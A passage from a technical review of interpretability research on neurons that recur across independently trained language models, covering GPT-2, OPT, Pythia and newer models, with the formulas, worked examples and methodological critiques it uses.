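| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

The two figures for GPT-2 medium are slightly inconsistent, since 1,253 of 98,304 neurons is 1.27%. The difference is about 44 neurons, too few to affect any conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues still give the range as 1–5% in the abstract of the June 2024 journal version.

Each share comes from comparing one reference model with the other four, so we don't know how much the share would change if a different model were the reference.

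### Agreement between seeds, and depth

Comparing only two networks, as the AlexNet study did, can't show whether a neuron without a match is rare in general or only missing from the other network. Gurnee and colleagues used five seeds. For each neuron, they found the best correlation in each of the other four models and compared the highest of the four with the lowest. The gap averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over universal ones. A universal neuron might therefore have a best correlation of 0.80 in one model and about 0.70 in the model where it matches worst. Neurons that match poorly in one model mostly match poorly in the others too.

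The best matches also tend to lie at a similar depth, even though the search covered every layer. In GPT-2 medium, only about one best match in 24 would fall in the same layer if depth made no difference. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that neurons perform computations specific to their depth.

This pattern covers all neurons, and about 99% of those in GPT-2 medium are not universal, so some of it may come from similarities between whole layers. Even an arbitrary mixture of the neurons in layer 10 might correlate best with a neuron in layer 10 of another model.

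Either way, the pattern can help narrow future searches, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only nearby layers in larger models. For two 24-layer models, comparing each layer with only the same layer and its immediate neighbours in the other model would reduce the layer pairs from 576 to 70.

### What universal neurons have in common

Universal neurons differ from other neurons in their weights and in how often they activate. Gurnee and colleagues ranked each universal neuron against all the neurons in its own layer, so that differences between layers would not distort the comparison. The same differences appeared in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M.

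Universal neurons usually have large incoming and outgoing weights. Training included weight decay, which penalizes the square of every weight, so a neuron with large weights adds a large penalty. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take large weights as a sign that the neuron is important.

They also tend to have a large negative bias, so their values before the nonlinearity are below zero on most tokens and they activate less often than other neurons.

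When they do activate, they can do so strongly. Two statistics of a neuron's values z before the nonlinearity capture this:

skew = E[(z − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis = E[(z − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Skew is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high values, and kurtosis is large when rare, extreme values account for much of the variation. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, which is about what Gurnee and colleagues found for non-universal neurons. A neuron whose value is −1 on 99% of tokens and 4 on the other 1% has a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. Universal neurons tend to have higher skew and kurtosis than non-universal ones, which is what we would expect of neurons that each detect one specific feature.

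It doesn't prove that, though, because a neuron that fires for two unrelated features, each on 0.5% of tokens, would have exactly the same skew and kurtosis. Neurons that activate rarely also qualify as universal more easily, because their baselines are low. A neuron with a baseline of 0.1 needs an average best correlation above 0.6 to count as universal, while one with a baseline of 0.35 needs more than 0.85. Part of the signature may therefore come from the definition of universality. But a neuron with a low baseline still needs a real match in the other models, so low baselines can't explain the whole pattern.

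Neurons at the other extreme are active on nearly every token. Almost all of them have incoming and outgoing weights that point in nearly opposite directions, with cosines as low as about −0.8. Such a neuron reads a direction in the residual stream and, when active, writes roughly the reverse. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlations. Gurnee and colleagues list the relationship among the results they can't fully explain.

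### Near-duplicates

Universal neurons often have lookalikes within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues mention 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. This seems wasteful, since one neuron with larger outgoing weights could do the work of several. They consider five explanations:

- Weight decay may reward splitting a neuron. If its incoming weights have length 1 and its outgoing weights length 4, the penalty is 1 + 16 = 17. Two copies with half the outgoing weight each cost 2 × (1 + 4) = 10.
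- Dropout can make spare copies useful. But these models applied it to the MLP layer's output and not to the neurons themselves.
- Some copies may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training.
- The neurons may agree on a common feature but also respond to different rare ones.
- Each neuron may detect the same feature with its own errors, so that together they give a better estimate. If the errors are independent, averaging four copies halves the typical error.

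To test these ideas, Gurnee and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons in the same model with nearly identical weights. They found very few, which is evidence against plain copying and for the last two explanations.

Fewer distinct functions recur than there are universal neurons, because some of these neurons are near-duplicates. The search lets any number of neurons share a best match, so all 105 beginning-of-text neurons could pair with a single neuron in another model. If all 105 are among the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, that one function accounts for 8% of the total. A one-to-one matching would probably find fewer matches.

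### Does the share fall as models grow?

The share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium is less than a third of that in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. They cite Bills and colleagues, who found that fewer neurons in larger models had good explanations in ordinary language.

Pythia-160M is a problem for this explanation. It has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, and each layer reads from a residual stream of the same width, yet its share is as low as GPT-2 medium's. Something other than size must account for that difference. The two models differ in several ways:

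| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | OpenWebText | the Pile |
| Dropout | 10% | none |
| How the model encodes word order | learned vector for each position | rotation inside the attention heads |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | 16-bit |

GPT-2 small also has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models, so near-duplicates may account for part of its lead. It has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, despite having only three-eighths as many neurons in total. Gurnee and colleagues compare the three models' distributions of correlations and describe GPT-2 small as the outlier. If it is, there may be no trend with model size.

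To settle this, researchers would need several seeds at each of several sizes, with everything else held fixed. Van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia models provide this up to 410 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 medium. De Varda and colleagues have used these models for rotation tests, but on the residual stream, not MLP neurons. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) used multiple Pythia seeds to study attention heads that attend to the previous token. Across architectures, larger models developed these heads on more similar schedules than smaller ones. This trend with size is the opposite of the one in the neuron counts, but it concerns when a type of component appears, which can be consistent even if no two neurons match.

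### Universal neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues examined five GPT-2 small models from the same Stanford collection after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through), using 5 million tokens from the Pile. They took one model as the reference, measured the share of its neurons that were universal against each of the other four, and averaged the four shares.

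| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The table suggests that most of the growth happened before the first measurement, although Nandan and colleagues describe it as steady. At every threshold, the share after 100,000 steps is 83–85% of the share after 300,000. Between the last two checkpoints, the share above 0.5 rises by only 0.15 percentage points. Without an earlier checkpoint, we can't tell whether universal neurons form in the first thousand steps or only close to step 100,000.

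The 5.71% is higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16% for the same kind of model, although it comes from an earlier point in training. The different criteria probably explain some of the gap. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.55, 0.52, 0.45 and 0.40 counts as universal in two of the four comparisons, but its average is 0.48, so it fails the stricter test. Other neurons pass on average but fail in some comparisons. This happens less often, because more neurons lie just below the 0.5 threshold than just above it. After 300,000 steps, 5.6% of neurons had an excess between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 3.3% between 0.5 and 0.6.

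Nandan and colleagues also measured persistence, the probability that a neuron universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. They found it was over 80%. It was above 90% in the last two of the model's 12 layers and lowest in layers 2–5 (counting from 0). Persistence from the first checkpoint to the third was slightly lower than between neighbouring checkpoints.

The total can therefore stay stable while individual neurons gain or lose universal status. If 80% of the universal neurons at 100,000 steps remained universal at 200,000, they would make up 3.8 percentage points of the later 5.56%. The other 1.8 points, nearly a third of the total, would be newly universal neurons. Some of these changes are probably minor, since a neuron whose excess falls from 0.51 to 0.49 stops being universal without changing much. A neuron can also stop being universal because its partner in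 the other model changed.

### What happens when universal neurons are removed

Recurring neurons might be common across seeds but unimportant to the models' predictions. To test this, Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of chosen neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They used two measures: the increase in the loss, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered predictions. For one token, the latter is

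KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to x as the next token. It is 0 if the predictions are identical.

Removing universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing non-universal ones changed them very little. The effect was much larger in the first layer than in any other. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

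This result is hard to accept as described because the two groups differ so much in size. After 300,000 steps, about 2,100 neurons were universal and about 34,800 were not. Nandan and colleagues write that they removed "all non-universal neurons" and mention no control group of equal size. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small predicts almost as well with 95% of its MLP neurons switched off. That would be far more surprising than the finding about universal neurons, and they don't discuss it. Perhaps they removed only a sample of non-universal neurons, equal in size to the universal group. That would make the comparison much more believable, but their description doesn't support this reading.

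A fair control group would match the universal neurons in weight size and layer as well as number. Universal neurons have larger weights than most, so removing one takes away more of the layer's output whenever it is active. If removing universal neurons still did more damage than removing matched ones, recurrence itself would be a sign of importance. Without such a control, the experiment supports the weaker claim that a small set of neurons, which happen to recur, matters to the model's performance.

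### Are neurons the wrong unit of analysis?

Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of recurring neurons they found as further evidence that neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". This assumes that if neurons were the right unit, most of them would recur in another training run.

That assumption is doubtful, because a neuron can be useful for explaining one model even if no other model contains it. The count also doesn't show whether the neurons behind a particular behaviour are universal. If a behaviour depends on 200 neurons out of 100,000, all or none of those 200 could be universal without much effect on the overall share.

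The strongest evidence for neurons as a unit comes from Arora and colleagues, whose Llama 3.1 8B circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement is as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. They scored a circuit C by keeping its neurons and replacing every other neuron's activation with its average:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron averaged. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.95. A reverse test averaged only the circuit's neurons to see whether the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests.

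Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers counted the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons, although no nonlinearity acts on each of those coordinates. When Arora and colleagues used the activations right after the nonlinearity, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

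They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. In most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

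These results weaken Gurnee and colleagues' inference but not their count, since Arora and colleagues did not compare seeds. Tracing the agreement circuit in all five GPT-2 medium models would show how many of its neurons are universal. A high share would mean that the neurons behind this behaviour recur even though most neurons don't, while a low share would mean that each seed has its own compact circuit.

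Transcoders provide a different kind of evidence. A transcoder is a wider, sparser network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer, hoping that its features will be easier to interpret than the layer's neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many of these features are copies of single neurons, with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such copies accounted for a large part of feature activity in the later layers, often more than half.

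They then trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Depending on the transcoder's size, 89–94% of the features that copied a neuron had a close match in the other transcoder. Among the remaining features, 9% had a close match when the transcoders were smallest and about 1% when they were largest.

Only the transcoder's seed changed in this experiment, and both transcoders imitated the same layer of the same trained model. The experiment shows that a model's neurons are a more stable description of that model than most of the features a transcoder learns. It can't show whether a second Gemma, trained from a new seed, would have the same neurons.

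De Varda and colleagues see these studies as part of a wider return to MLP neurons, and cite Cammarata's argument that neurons and circuits are already clean enough to study directly. But they caution that a special axis need not have a single meaning. A neuron may respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random direction does.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's own results show that many neurons mix features. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when only their strongest activations were considered, but clearly harder over the full range of activations. Neurons also missed very specific features. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never did. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLP layers into separate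 "experts", reached 20.1%. The case for neurons is therefore strongest for their highest activations and for fairly common features.

Correlating neurons over all tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues did, may also lower the universal count, because weak and ambiguous activations count along with strong ones. Suppose two neurons respond identically to one feature, but that feature accounts for only 40% of each neuron's variance and the rest is unrelated. Their correlation is 0.4, so they can't pass a threshold of 0.5 even before subtracting the baseline. Matching neurons by their strongest activations alone might reveal more partners, particularly among neurons that mix a clear main feature with weaker ones.

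## What the recurring language-model neurons respond to

Only about one in eighty neurons in GPT-2 medium is universal, but most of these seem to respond to something simple, such as a particular word, a comma in the previous token or a position in the text. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families. A separate study found some of the same families in much larger models, but it compared models of different sizes rather than models trained from different seeds.

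### Scoring an explanation

Each test gives every token in the text a yes-or-no label. Some labels come from the token's spelling, such as whether it contains a digit or is all capitals. Others come from spaCy, a software library that identifies parts of speech, grammatical roles and word forms. A neuron's score on a test is the reduction in variance,

1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

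Here v is the neuron's activation vector, y is the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), and β is the share of tokens labeled yes. σ²(v | y = 1) is the variance of the activations over the tokens labeled yes. The score is 1 if the label fully determines the activation, and 0 if the average activation is the same for both labels. Gurnee and colleagues note that regression trees, a standard prediction method, use the same quantity to decide how to split data.

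For example, suppose two of ten tokens contain a digit, and a neuron's activations on them are 4 and 6. On the other eight tokens, its activation is 0 four times and 1 four times. The variance is 1 over the digit tokens, 0.25 over the others and 3.64 over all ten, so the score is

1 − (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) / 3.64 = 0.89

A label that covered one of the 0s and one of the 1s instead would score only 0.06.

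For a yes-or-no label, this score equals the squared correlation between the label and the activation, so it penalises neurons that mix features. A neuron that responds equally to two unrelated, equally rare words scores only about 0.5 for each. The tests can also find only explanations that someone thought to write down. Gurnee and colleagues report no matching breakdown for non-universal neurons, so the families they describe show what universal neurons respond to, but not how much easier these neurons are to interpret than the rest.

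### The families in GPT-2

| Family | What activates an example neuron | Usual depth (first layer = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The word "on" | Layers 0–1 |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous-token | Any token that follows a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | Certain positions in the text, whatever the words | Layers 0–2 |
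| Syntax | Negation, plurals or a verb form | No particular depth |
| Semantic | Places in Canada, or medical writing | None given |

Unigram neurons are the most common. Each activates almost only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. GPT-2's vocabulary often has separate tokens for the same word with and without a capital letter, and with and without a space before it. The same letters can also be a whole word or part of a longer one. For example, "an" is a word by itself, the start of "anagram" and the middle of "Gigantism". Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Some duplicates respond to all these variants in the same way, while others respond to them differently.

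Gurnee and colleagues found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters. GPT-2 receives a common word as a single token from a vocabulary of 50,257, without its spelling, so it must learn from the training text which tokens begin with the same letter. The other eight letters may also have alphabet neurons, but with matches too weak to meet the threshold for universality.

Gurnee and colleagues discovered the previous-token family after they happened to notice a neuron that seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma. They shifted all the unigram labels by one token, ran the tests again, and found many more previous-token neurons. These neurons sit deeper than unigram neurons, possibly because an attention head must first bring in information about the previous token.

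Syntax neurons appear throughout the network. Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, and are the hardest to test for because no software library supplies the right labels. Gurnee and colleagues instead labelled texts by source, such as medical abstracts, and by topic, using topics from a statistical model that they named by hand. They found separate neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many that were always active on text in languages other than English. They expect these rough labels missed many other interpretable neurons.

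### Why detect a token that the model has just read?

Unigram neurons seem redundant. The residual stream starts with the token's embedding, a vector learned for that vocabulary entry, so it already identifies the token. A neuron that activates only for "on" adds roughly the same vector every time "on" appears. The embedding of "on" could have included that vector, leaving the neuron free for something else.

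Gurnee and colleagues suggest that embeddings may not have room for all the information the model needs about a token, and that unigram neurons act as an "extended" embedding. This is plausible for GPT-2 medium, which has to fit 50,257 token vectors into 1,024 dimensions, so they inevitably overlap. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score candidates for the next one. Changing the embedding of "on" would therefore also change when the model predicts "on", while a neuron can add information about the input without this side effect. Timing could matter as well, because a neuron in layer 0 adds its output after that layer's attention heads have run.

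These neurons may be important as well as common. Nandan and colleagues found that removing universal neurons did the most damage in the first layer, where unigram and position neurons are both common. However, they did not sort the removed neurons by family.

### Token detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta that ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either exactly off or on for each token, and they relied only on this distinction. They called a neuron a token detector if it met three conditions:

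1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. Among these, some tokens activate it at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Those reliable tokens together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons. Smaller models had fewer detectors. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

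Together, the detectors in the largest model covered more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary, although no single layer covered more than about 1,500. Each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers did not. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rose and then fell with depth. Models with at least 13 billion parameters already had many in the first layer.

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. A trigram detector could respond to up to 50 three-token sequences. Larger models again had more of these neurons, and the number of trigrams the neurons covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

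These counts aren't comparable with the number of unigram neurons in GPT-2, because the OPT test doesn't measure how strongly a neuron activates. A neuron that is strongly active on "weather" and faintly active on hundreds of other words fails that test but can score well on reduction in variance, the measure used for GPT-2.

Many token detectors also appear to remove information about the token they detect. Voita and colleagues multiplied each detector's output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. One detector for "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lowered the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of detectors lowered the scores of the tokens that activate them, compared with about half if their output directions were random. Researchers had mostly assumed that information about the current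 token gradually gets buried as layers add information about the next one. These weights suggest that the model also subtracts information about the current token, although Voita and colleagues did not test whether this makes the token harder to identify.

Unigram neurons may help erase the current token's identity, which embeddings can't do. The model needs that identity as input, so anything that removes it has to act later.

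### Neurons that track position

GPT-2 and OPT also add a learned vector for each position in the text, so position neurons raise the same puzzle as unigram neurons. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a token's position and whether a neuron is active:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f))]

Here T is the length of the text (2,048 tokens), fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores 0.69, while a neuron whose activity doesn't depend on position scores 0. Voita and colleagues counted any neuron above 0.05 as positional. Gurnee and colleagues used the same measure to find position neurons in GPT-2.

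Voita and colleagues began looking for position neurons after noticing some that were active only at the first few positions. But a neuron that is always on at the first five positions and off everywhere else scores only 0.017, which is below the threshold for counting as a position neuron.

In smaller OPT models, the most common type of position neuron is on for some ranges of positions and off for the ranges between them. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten of these neurons with staggered ranges. Together they cover every position, and none of the ten is redundant. Larger models lack this type, and their position neurons follow coarser patterns, such as being off after a certain position. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models rely less on exact position.

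They also trained two smaller-scale replicas of the 125-million-parameter model, one with position vectors and one without. Both developed strong position neurons, so these neurons don't simply copy the position vectors. Only the model with position vectors developed the alternating type, which was absent after 150,000 batches but present after 300,000. So models with the same design can contain different kinds of position neuron depending on how long they train.

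### The same kind or the same neuron?

Gurnee et al. and Voita et al. both found recurring neurons, but in different senses. Gurnee et al. found individual GPT-2 neurons with a counterpart in each of several other GPT-2 models that activates on the same tokens. Voita et al. found neurons that fit the same description in OPT models of different sizes, but did not match individual neurons across models.

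Finding the same kind of neuron in two networks is much weaker evidence that they have the same neurons than finding individual neurons that match. Suppose two language models each have detectors for 10,000 of 50,000 tokens. If the two sets of tokens were independent, they would share only about 2,000, so 80% of the tokens with a detector in one model would have none in the other. Real models probably overlap more, since word frequencies in the training text could favour the same tokens in both.

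The OPT results also come from one trained model per size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the seed. The trends run across several sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But the 350-million-parameter model is an exception. It has position neurons but no dead ones, and its neurons are far less selective for particular tokens. Voita and colleagues attribute this to where it normalises the residual stream. It is the only model in the family that does so after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. A kind of neuron can therefore be common across a wide range of sizes and still disappear after a change that seems minor.

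### Dead neurons

Dead neurons are the clearest example of a group that recurs across models even though its individual members can't be matched. Voita and colleagues call a neuron dead if it never activated in a varied text sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. Except in the 350-million-parameter model, dead neurons were almost all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

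Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent a limited number of simple patterns, such as words and short phrases. A large model can have dedicated neurons for many of these patterns, with neurons left over. Later layers have to represent a much larger number of finer concepts.

Some of these neurons may be active, but very rarely. If a neuron is never active in 20 million independent tokens, we can be about 95% sure that it is active on fewer than one token in 7 million. OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, so a neuron at that limit could have been active about 27,000 times during training.

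Dead neurons all have the same activation vector of zeros, so their correlations are undefined and no other measure based on activations could tell them apart. In a layer where 70% of neurons are dead, at most 30% can have a match in the other network, however similar the two networks are.

Dead neurons are harder to define with GeLU because its output is never exactly zero for a negative input. It is −0.004 at z = −3 and about −0.000001 at z = −5. If a GPT-2 neuron's weighted sum plus bias stays between −5 and −3 on every token, the neuron contributes almost nothing, but its correlation with other neurons is still defined. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the neuron could even count as universal. Researchers who study GeLU models therefore have to choose how close to zero a neuron's output must stay for it to count as dead.

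Newer activation functions differ in how often they output exactly zero. In *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026), 86% of activations were exactly zero with squared ReLU, compared with about one in 85 million with SwiGLU, a smooth function that many current models use. *BitSparse* (2026) reports 93% zeros for Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU. Every neuron could be off for most tokens and on for the rest, so these percentages are not the share of neurons that are dead.

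Other studies have counted dead neurons directly, with various criteria:

- *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found more of them in the early layers of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, but consistently few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It suggests that the smooth function in the latter group, SiLU, is the reason. That can't be the whole story, because Phi-2 uses GeLU, which is also smooth.
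- *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained models with a penalty that encourages inactive neurons. At the recommended setting, more than 30% were never active during a training step of about a million tokens, without an obvious loss of performance.
- *Aurora* (2026) found many dead neurons in the early layers of Rnj-1, an open-weight model, but fewer than 0.1% in each layer after the tenth. In another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the first layer's neurons were dead.

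*Aurora* also tested Rnj-1 on four datasets, and 99.8% of the model's dead neurons were dead on all of them. This makes it less likely that these neurons only seemed dead because one dataset lacked the kind of text they respond to.

Dead neurons are also hard to match by their weights, because there is little left of the weights to compare. *Stochastic activations* (2025) identified dead neurons as those whose incoming weight vectors had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length.

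### The families in newer models

Researchers have found several of these kinds of neuron in newer models. The forum post *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* points to a neuron in Llama-3-8B that activates strongly on the token "Android". In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found syntax neurons that work across languages, including one for plural nouns and another that activates before forms of the verb "to be". *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) sorted neurons in Tamil-first and Gemma models by the 20 tokens on which each was most active. The Gemma neurons that were active in more than one language responded to topics, such as news of police violence in Tamil and English. AI agents, which read English more reliably than Tamil, wrote the neuron descriptions.

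Detecting sequences of tokens is also widespread, at least at the level of whole layers. Models often receive a word in pieces and must reassemble it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites an early example of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in Llama2-7B. In layer 1, attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP layer combines it with the last piece's embedding. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. The process took five to ten layers in models with learned position vectors and one to five in models with rotary position encoding, which conveys position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads. GPT-2 has learned position vectors, so the location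 of its previous-token neurons, in layers 4–6, is consistent with this result. Similar neurons may appear earlier in newer models, most of which use rotary encoding.

Rotary encoding could also make position neurons rarer. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained probes to predict a token's position from a model's hidden states. The probes explained 99% of the variance in the first two layers of a model with position vectors, but never more than 32% in a rotary model. But these models were encoders, in which each token can attend to the whole text. In GPT-style models, tokens can attend only to earlier ones, and the OPT replica without position vectors shows that such models can develop position neurons anyway.

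Most current models also have gated MLP layers, usually SwiGLU, as *Prox* (2026) notes. A gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and its activation is

a = (w_up · x) × SiLU(w_gate · x)

where SiLU is a smooth function similar to GeLU. The first factor can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly active in a positive or a negative direction. For example, one of Arora and colleagues' neurons is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

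In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared what gated neurons read with what they write in twelve models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tended to strengthen the direction they detect, and in later layers they tended to weaken it. This pattern could exist in the same model as the seemingly opposite OPT result, where erasing neurons were in the first half of the layers. Gerstner and Schütze describe the typical neuron in each layer, and token detectors are a tiny minority.

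They also point out that reversing the signs of both w_up and the outgoing weights of a neuron in a gated model leaves its effect unchanged but reverses the sign of its activation. Models trained from two seeds could therefore learn the same neuron with opposite signs and a correlation of −1, and the usual search for the highest positive correlation would miss the match. A count of universal neurons in gated models would have to ignore the sign of the correlation.

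*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since matched individual neurons across independently trained language and vision models. It pairs two neurons only if each is the other's most correlated partner, and filters out unreliable pairs. This is stricter than the semi-matching used for GPT-2, because several near-duplicate neurons can't all be matched to the same neuron.

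## What the recurring language-model neurons do to the output

A neuron that activates after the words "born in" could make a year more or less likely as the next token. We can determine which from its outgoing weights, but not from its activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also sorted GPT-2 neurons by their effect on the model's predictions, and later studies added more categories.

| Role | What the neuron does when active | Where researchers have shown it |
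|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises the scores of a related set of tokens | All five GPT-2 medium seeds, and single GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models |
| Suppression | Lowers the scores of a related set of tokens | The same models |
| Partition | Raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | One GPT-2 medium seed |
| Entropy | Makes the whole prediction less certain | One seed each of GPT-2 small and medium, and single models from other families |
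| Token-frequency | Shifts the prediction towards or away from common tokens | Single GPT-2 and Pythia models |
| Attention-deactivation | Turns down an attention head | One GPT-2 medium seed |

The evidence that these roles recur is uneven. Gurnee and colleagues compared all five GPT-2 medium seeds only for prediction and suppression neurons. They measured how common each kind was in each seed but did not pair individual neurons across seeds. They also list entropy and attention deactivation among the roles of universal neurons, but they showed each role in only one seed per model size and gave no correlation scores for the neurons involved.

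### Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A neuron with activation a and output vector w_out (its column of W_out) changes the logits by about

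a W_U w_out

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so raising every logit by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but raising a single token's logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. A neuron's direct effect on the output therefore depends on how unevenly it changes the logits across the vocabulary.

All the GPT-2 seeds use the same vocabulary, so these lists of 50,257 effects are comparable between seeds, even though the coordinates of the residual stream are not. Researchers could use them to check whether two neurons that activate on the same tokens also have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues did not report such a check, so a neuron's partner in another seed could activate on the same text but affect the output differently.

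The product W_U w_out only approximates a neuron's effect on the output, because it leaves out how later layers respond to the neuron and how the final layer norm rescales the vector. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the layer-norm error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small and found that estimates that held the layer norm's scale fixed were wrong by about half of the true effect on average. They did not measure this error for neurons, but it matters a great deal for entropy neurons.

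### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues applied the automated tests they had used on activations to the logit effects of universal neurons. One neuron raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years, and barely affects other tokens. Another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A third raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't, so it helps determine whether the next token starts a new word.

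Three statistics of a neuron's logit effects separate these types without any need to know which tokens are involved. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens:

| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: +1 on 300 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.006 | 12.8 | 165 |
| Suppression: −1 on 300 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.006 | −12.8 | 165 |
| Partition: +1 on half, −1 on the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

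Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, because a few tokens account for most of the effect, but their skews have opposite signs. Partition neurons have high variance instead. Real neurons also have small effects on all the other tokens, which makes the statistics less extreme. If these effects are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the kurtosis in the first two rows falls from 165 to about 26. When Gurnee and colleagues examined skew in the last four layers, they kept only neurons with a kurtosis above 10.

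In the later layers of the GPT-2 medium model they studied most closely, almost all universal neurons were of one of these three types. They then calculated the statistics for every neuron in all five seeds, universal or not, and found that the pattern across layers was nearly the same in each seed. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the halfway point, and suppression neurons suddenly become much more numerous at the very end.

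GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them, which could have created this pattern artificially. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) extended it to eleven GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, though their numbers varied far more between models than their location did. In Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, several times their share in GPT-2 or Pythia.

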